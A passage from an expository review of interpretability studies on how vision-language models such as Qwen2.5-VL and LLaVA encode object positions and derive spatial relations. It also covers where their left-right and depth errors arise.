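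The same paper proposes that models process location first and relations later. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a probe predicted each image token's grid position most accurately around layer 10 of the language model, while the logit lens showed the correct relation at the last token only after layer 19. This order is plausible, but the two methods measure different things, and a probe trained to find the relation might have detected it earlier than the logit lens did, especially at the words of the question.

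### Successive steps

Most of these findings describe successive steps. For "Is the dog to the left or right of the cat?", the evidence suggests this sequence:

1. The image encoder marks the image tokens with their places.
2. In the early and middle layers of the language model, the words "dog" and "cat" receive the places of the matching objects.
3. The model derives the relation from these places at the words of the question.
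4. The last token reads the result and produces "left" or "right".

A question such as "What colour is the square to the left of the green one?" has a different last step, because the model has to return to the image tokens for the colour once it has worked out the place. Salazar and colleagues use this difference to reconcile two results that seem to conflict. The image tokens mattered until about layer 24 for the colours of squares, but for the positions of two objects in photographs they stopped mattering in the middle layers, once the word tokens held the information.

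Some direct evidence supports the link between the first two steps. *Linear Mechanisms* reports that a linear map from position encodings to spatial IDs, using only three dimensions, explains about 85% of the variation in the IDs. But the grid has only 16 places, so many vectors that change smoothly across a picture could fit such a map.

No one has tested the whole sequence in one model. A direct test would mirror the encoder's position code and then copy the vectors at "dog" and "cat" from an ordinary run into the mirrored run. If the model then gave its original answer, the vectors at those words would be carrying the encoder's position signal.

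### Wrong places or wrong use?

*Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models* also uses spatial IDs to diagnose errors. In LLaVA-1.5-7B and an 11-billion-parameter Llama model, wrong answers tended to come with IDs that encoded the wrong locations for the objects, so the reasoning that follows may be sound but start from incorrect information.

To examine earlier stages of the models, the researchers blurred parts of the picture. Blurring the object affected LLaVA's wrong answers less than its right ones, and blurring other places affected them more. They conclude that its image encoder had often failed to detect the object. The Llama model showed no such difference, which suggests that its errors arise in the transfer from image tokens to words. These results compare groups of right and wrong answers, and the researchers call their diagnosis preliminary. LLaVA's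 language model might instead have attended to the wrong part of a well-encoded picture.

Training can improve the later steps while the encoder stays the same. Cui and colleagues studied SpatialLadder, a version of Qwen2.5-VL-3B trained on spatial tasks. Its language model kept the full improvement on CV-Bench when they combined it with the original image encoder. The reverse combination, SpatialLadder's encoder with the original language model, scored 4 points lower than the original Qwen model, perhaps because the two parts no longer fitted together. In this model, the original encoder already supplied enough information for better answers.

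### Do large image tokens drown out position?

Another proposed cause is that the size of LLaVA's image vectors suppresses the position encoding in its language model, a finding that Cui and colleagues attribute to *Beyond Semantics* (Qi and colleagues, 2025). Randomly shuffling the image tokens of LLaVA-1.5 barely changed its accuracy on CV-Bench, but sharply lowered it on a synthetic test that the model couldn't solve by recognising familiar scenes.

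The small effect on CV-Bench is compatible with LLaVA using spatial information, because each token still carries the position the encoder gave it, wherever it stands in the sequence. The shuffle removes only the language model's secondary source of that information, the order of the tokens. If large vectors mask this source, the loss should matter most when the encoder's signal is poor or missing. The synthetic test shows that token order can matter, but Cui and colleagues did not measure vector size in their own models, so it remains open whether the explanation holds for newer models.

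### Height and distance

In a photograph taken at eye level, objects farther away on the ground appear higher in the picture. *Why Far Looks Up* (2026), as Cui and colleagues summarise it, finds that vision-language models use this cue and tend to judge the higher of two objects to be farther away. This shortcut fails when, for example, a lamp hangs close to the camera.

Cui and colleagues tested whether the cue comes from the encoder's vertical position code. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, mirroring the rows changed 43.9% of the answers about depth, while mirroring the columns changed 19.7%. Mirroring the rows changed 51% of the answers that followed the cue but only 17% of those that went against it. Randomly rearranging the rows produced a weaker version of the same pattern. The model therefore needs an intact vertical code to use the cue, but the experiment doesn't show that flipping the code reverses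 the cue.

Height is often a useful cue for judging which object is farther away. On CV-Bench, the higher object was farther away in 84.9% of the questions where the cue applied, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answers followed the cue equally often. The errors come from failing to recognise the exceptions. Better depth perception may not be enough to prevent these errors. *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues* (2026), cited by Cui and colleagues, found that the right depth order could still be read from the objects' image tokens when the model followed a misleading cue.

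Height and depth also share a direction in LLaVA-1.5-7B's spatial IDs. When researchers steered an object's word with IDs from higher or lower in the picture, the model's answers about "front" and "behind" shifted along with its answers about "above" and "below". This shows that the model mixes the two dimensions. It doesn't show that the model treats higher objects as farther away, because *Linear Mechanisms* is inconsistent about whether "above" goes with "front" or "behind".

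### Who is left of whom?

A model can represent where a mug and a plate are and still confuse which one the question is about. If the mug is to the left of the plate, then the plate is to the right of the mug, so swapping the two in the question should change the answer. Cui and colleagues made this swap in their CV-Bench questions, which come with photographs. In 64–93% of the errors, depending on the model and the axis, the answer stayed the same after the swap.

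Several faults would produce this pattern:

- The model prefers one word. Qwen2.5-VL-3B answered "left" to 71% of the left–right questions, although "left" was right for only 48%.
- It ignores the second object and reports which half of the picture the first one is in. If both objects are in the left half, it says "left" for each.
- It fails to find one of the objects.
- It has both places but doesn't keep track of which belongs to the object in question and which to the reference object.

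A model's answer for a plain grey picture helps to show whether it prefers "left" or "right" regardless of the image. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, 93% of the wrong left–right answers matched the grey-picture answer, compared with 63% of the correct ones. In the 7B version, 66% of wrong answers and 50% of correct ones matched, and InternVL3-2B's wrong answers matched no more often than its correct ones. A preferred word thus explains many of the errors in Qwen2.5-VL-3B, but far fewer in the other two models.

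Only the last fault is a failure to bind roles. *Who Is Left of Whom?* (2026) uses activation patching to trace how the language model assigns objects to these roles, according to Cui and colleagues. It intervenes in the language model rather than the image encoder, so it complements the mirroring experiments. Researchers could find out how many errors come from confused roles by taking wrong answers where the spatial IDs at both words are correct and swapping the IDs. If the answer stays the same, the model isn't using the places. If it changes, the error probably lies in how the model assigns the places to the two roles.
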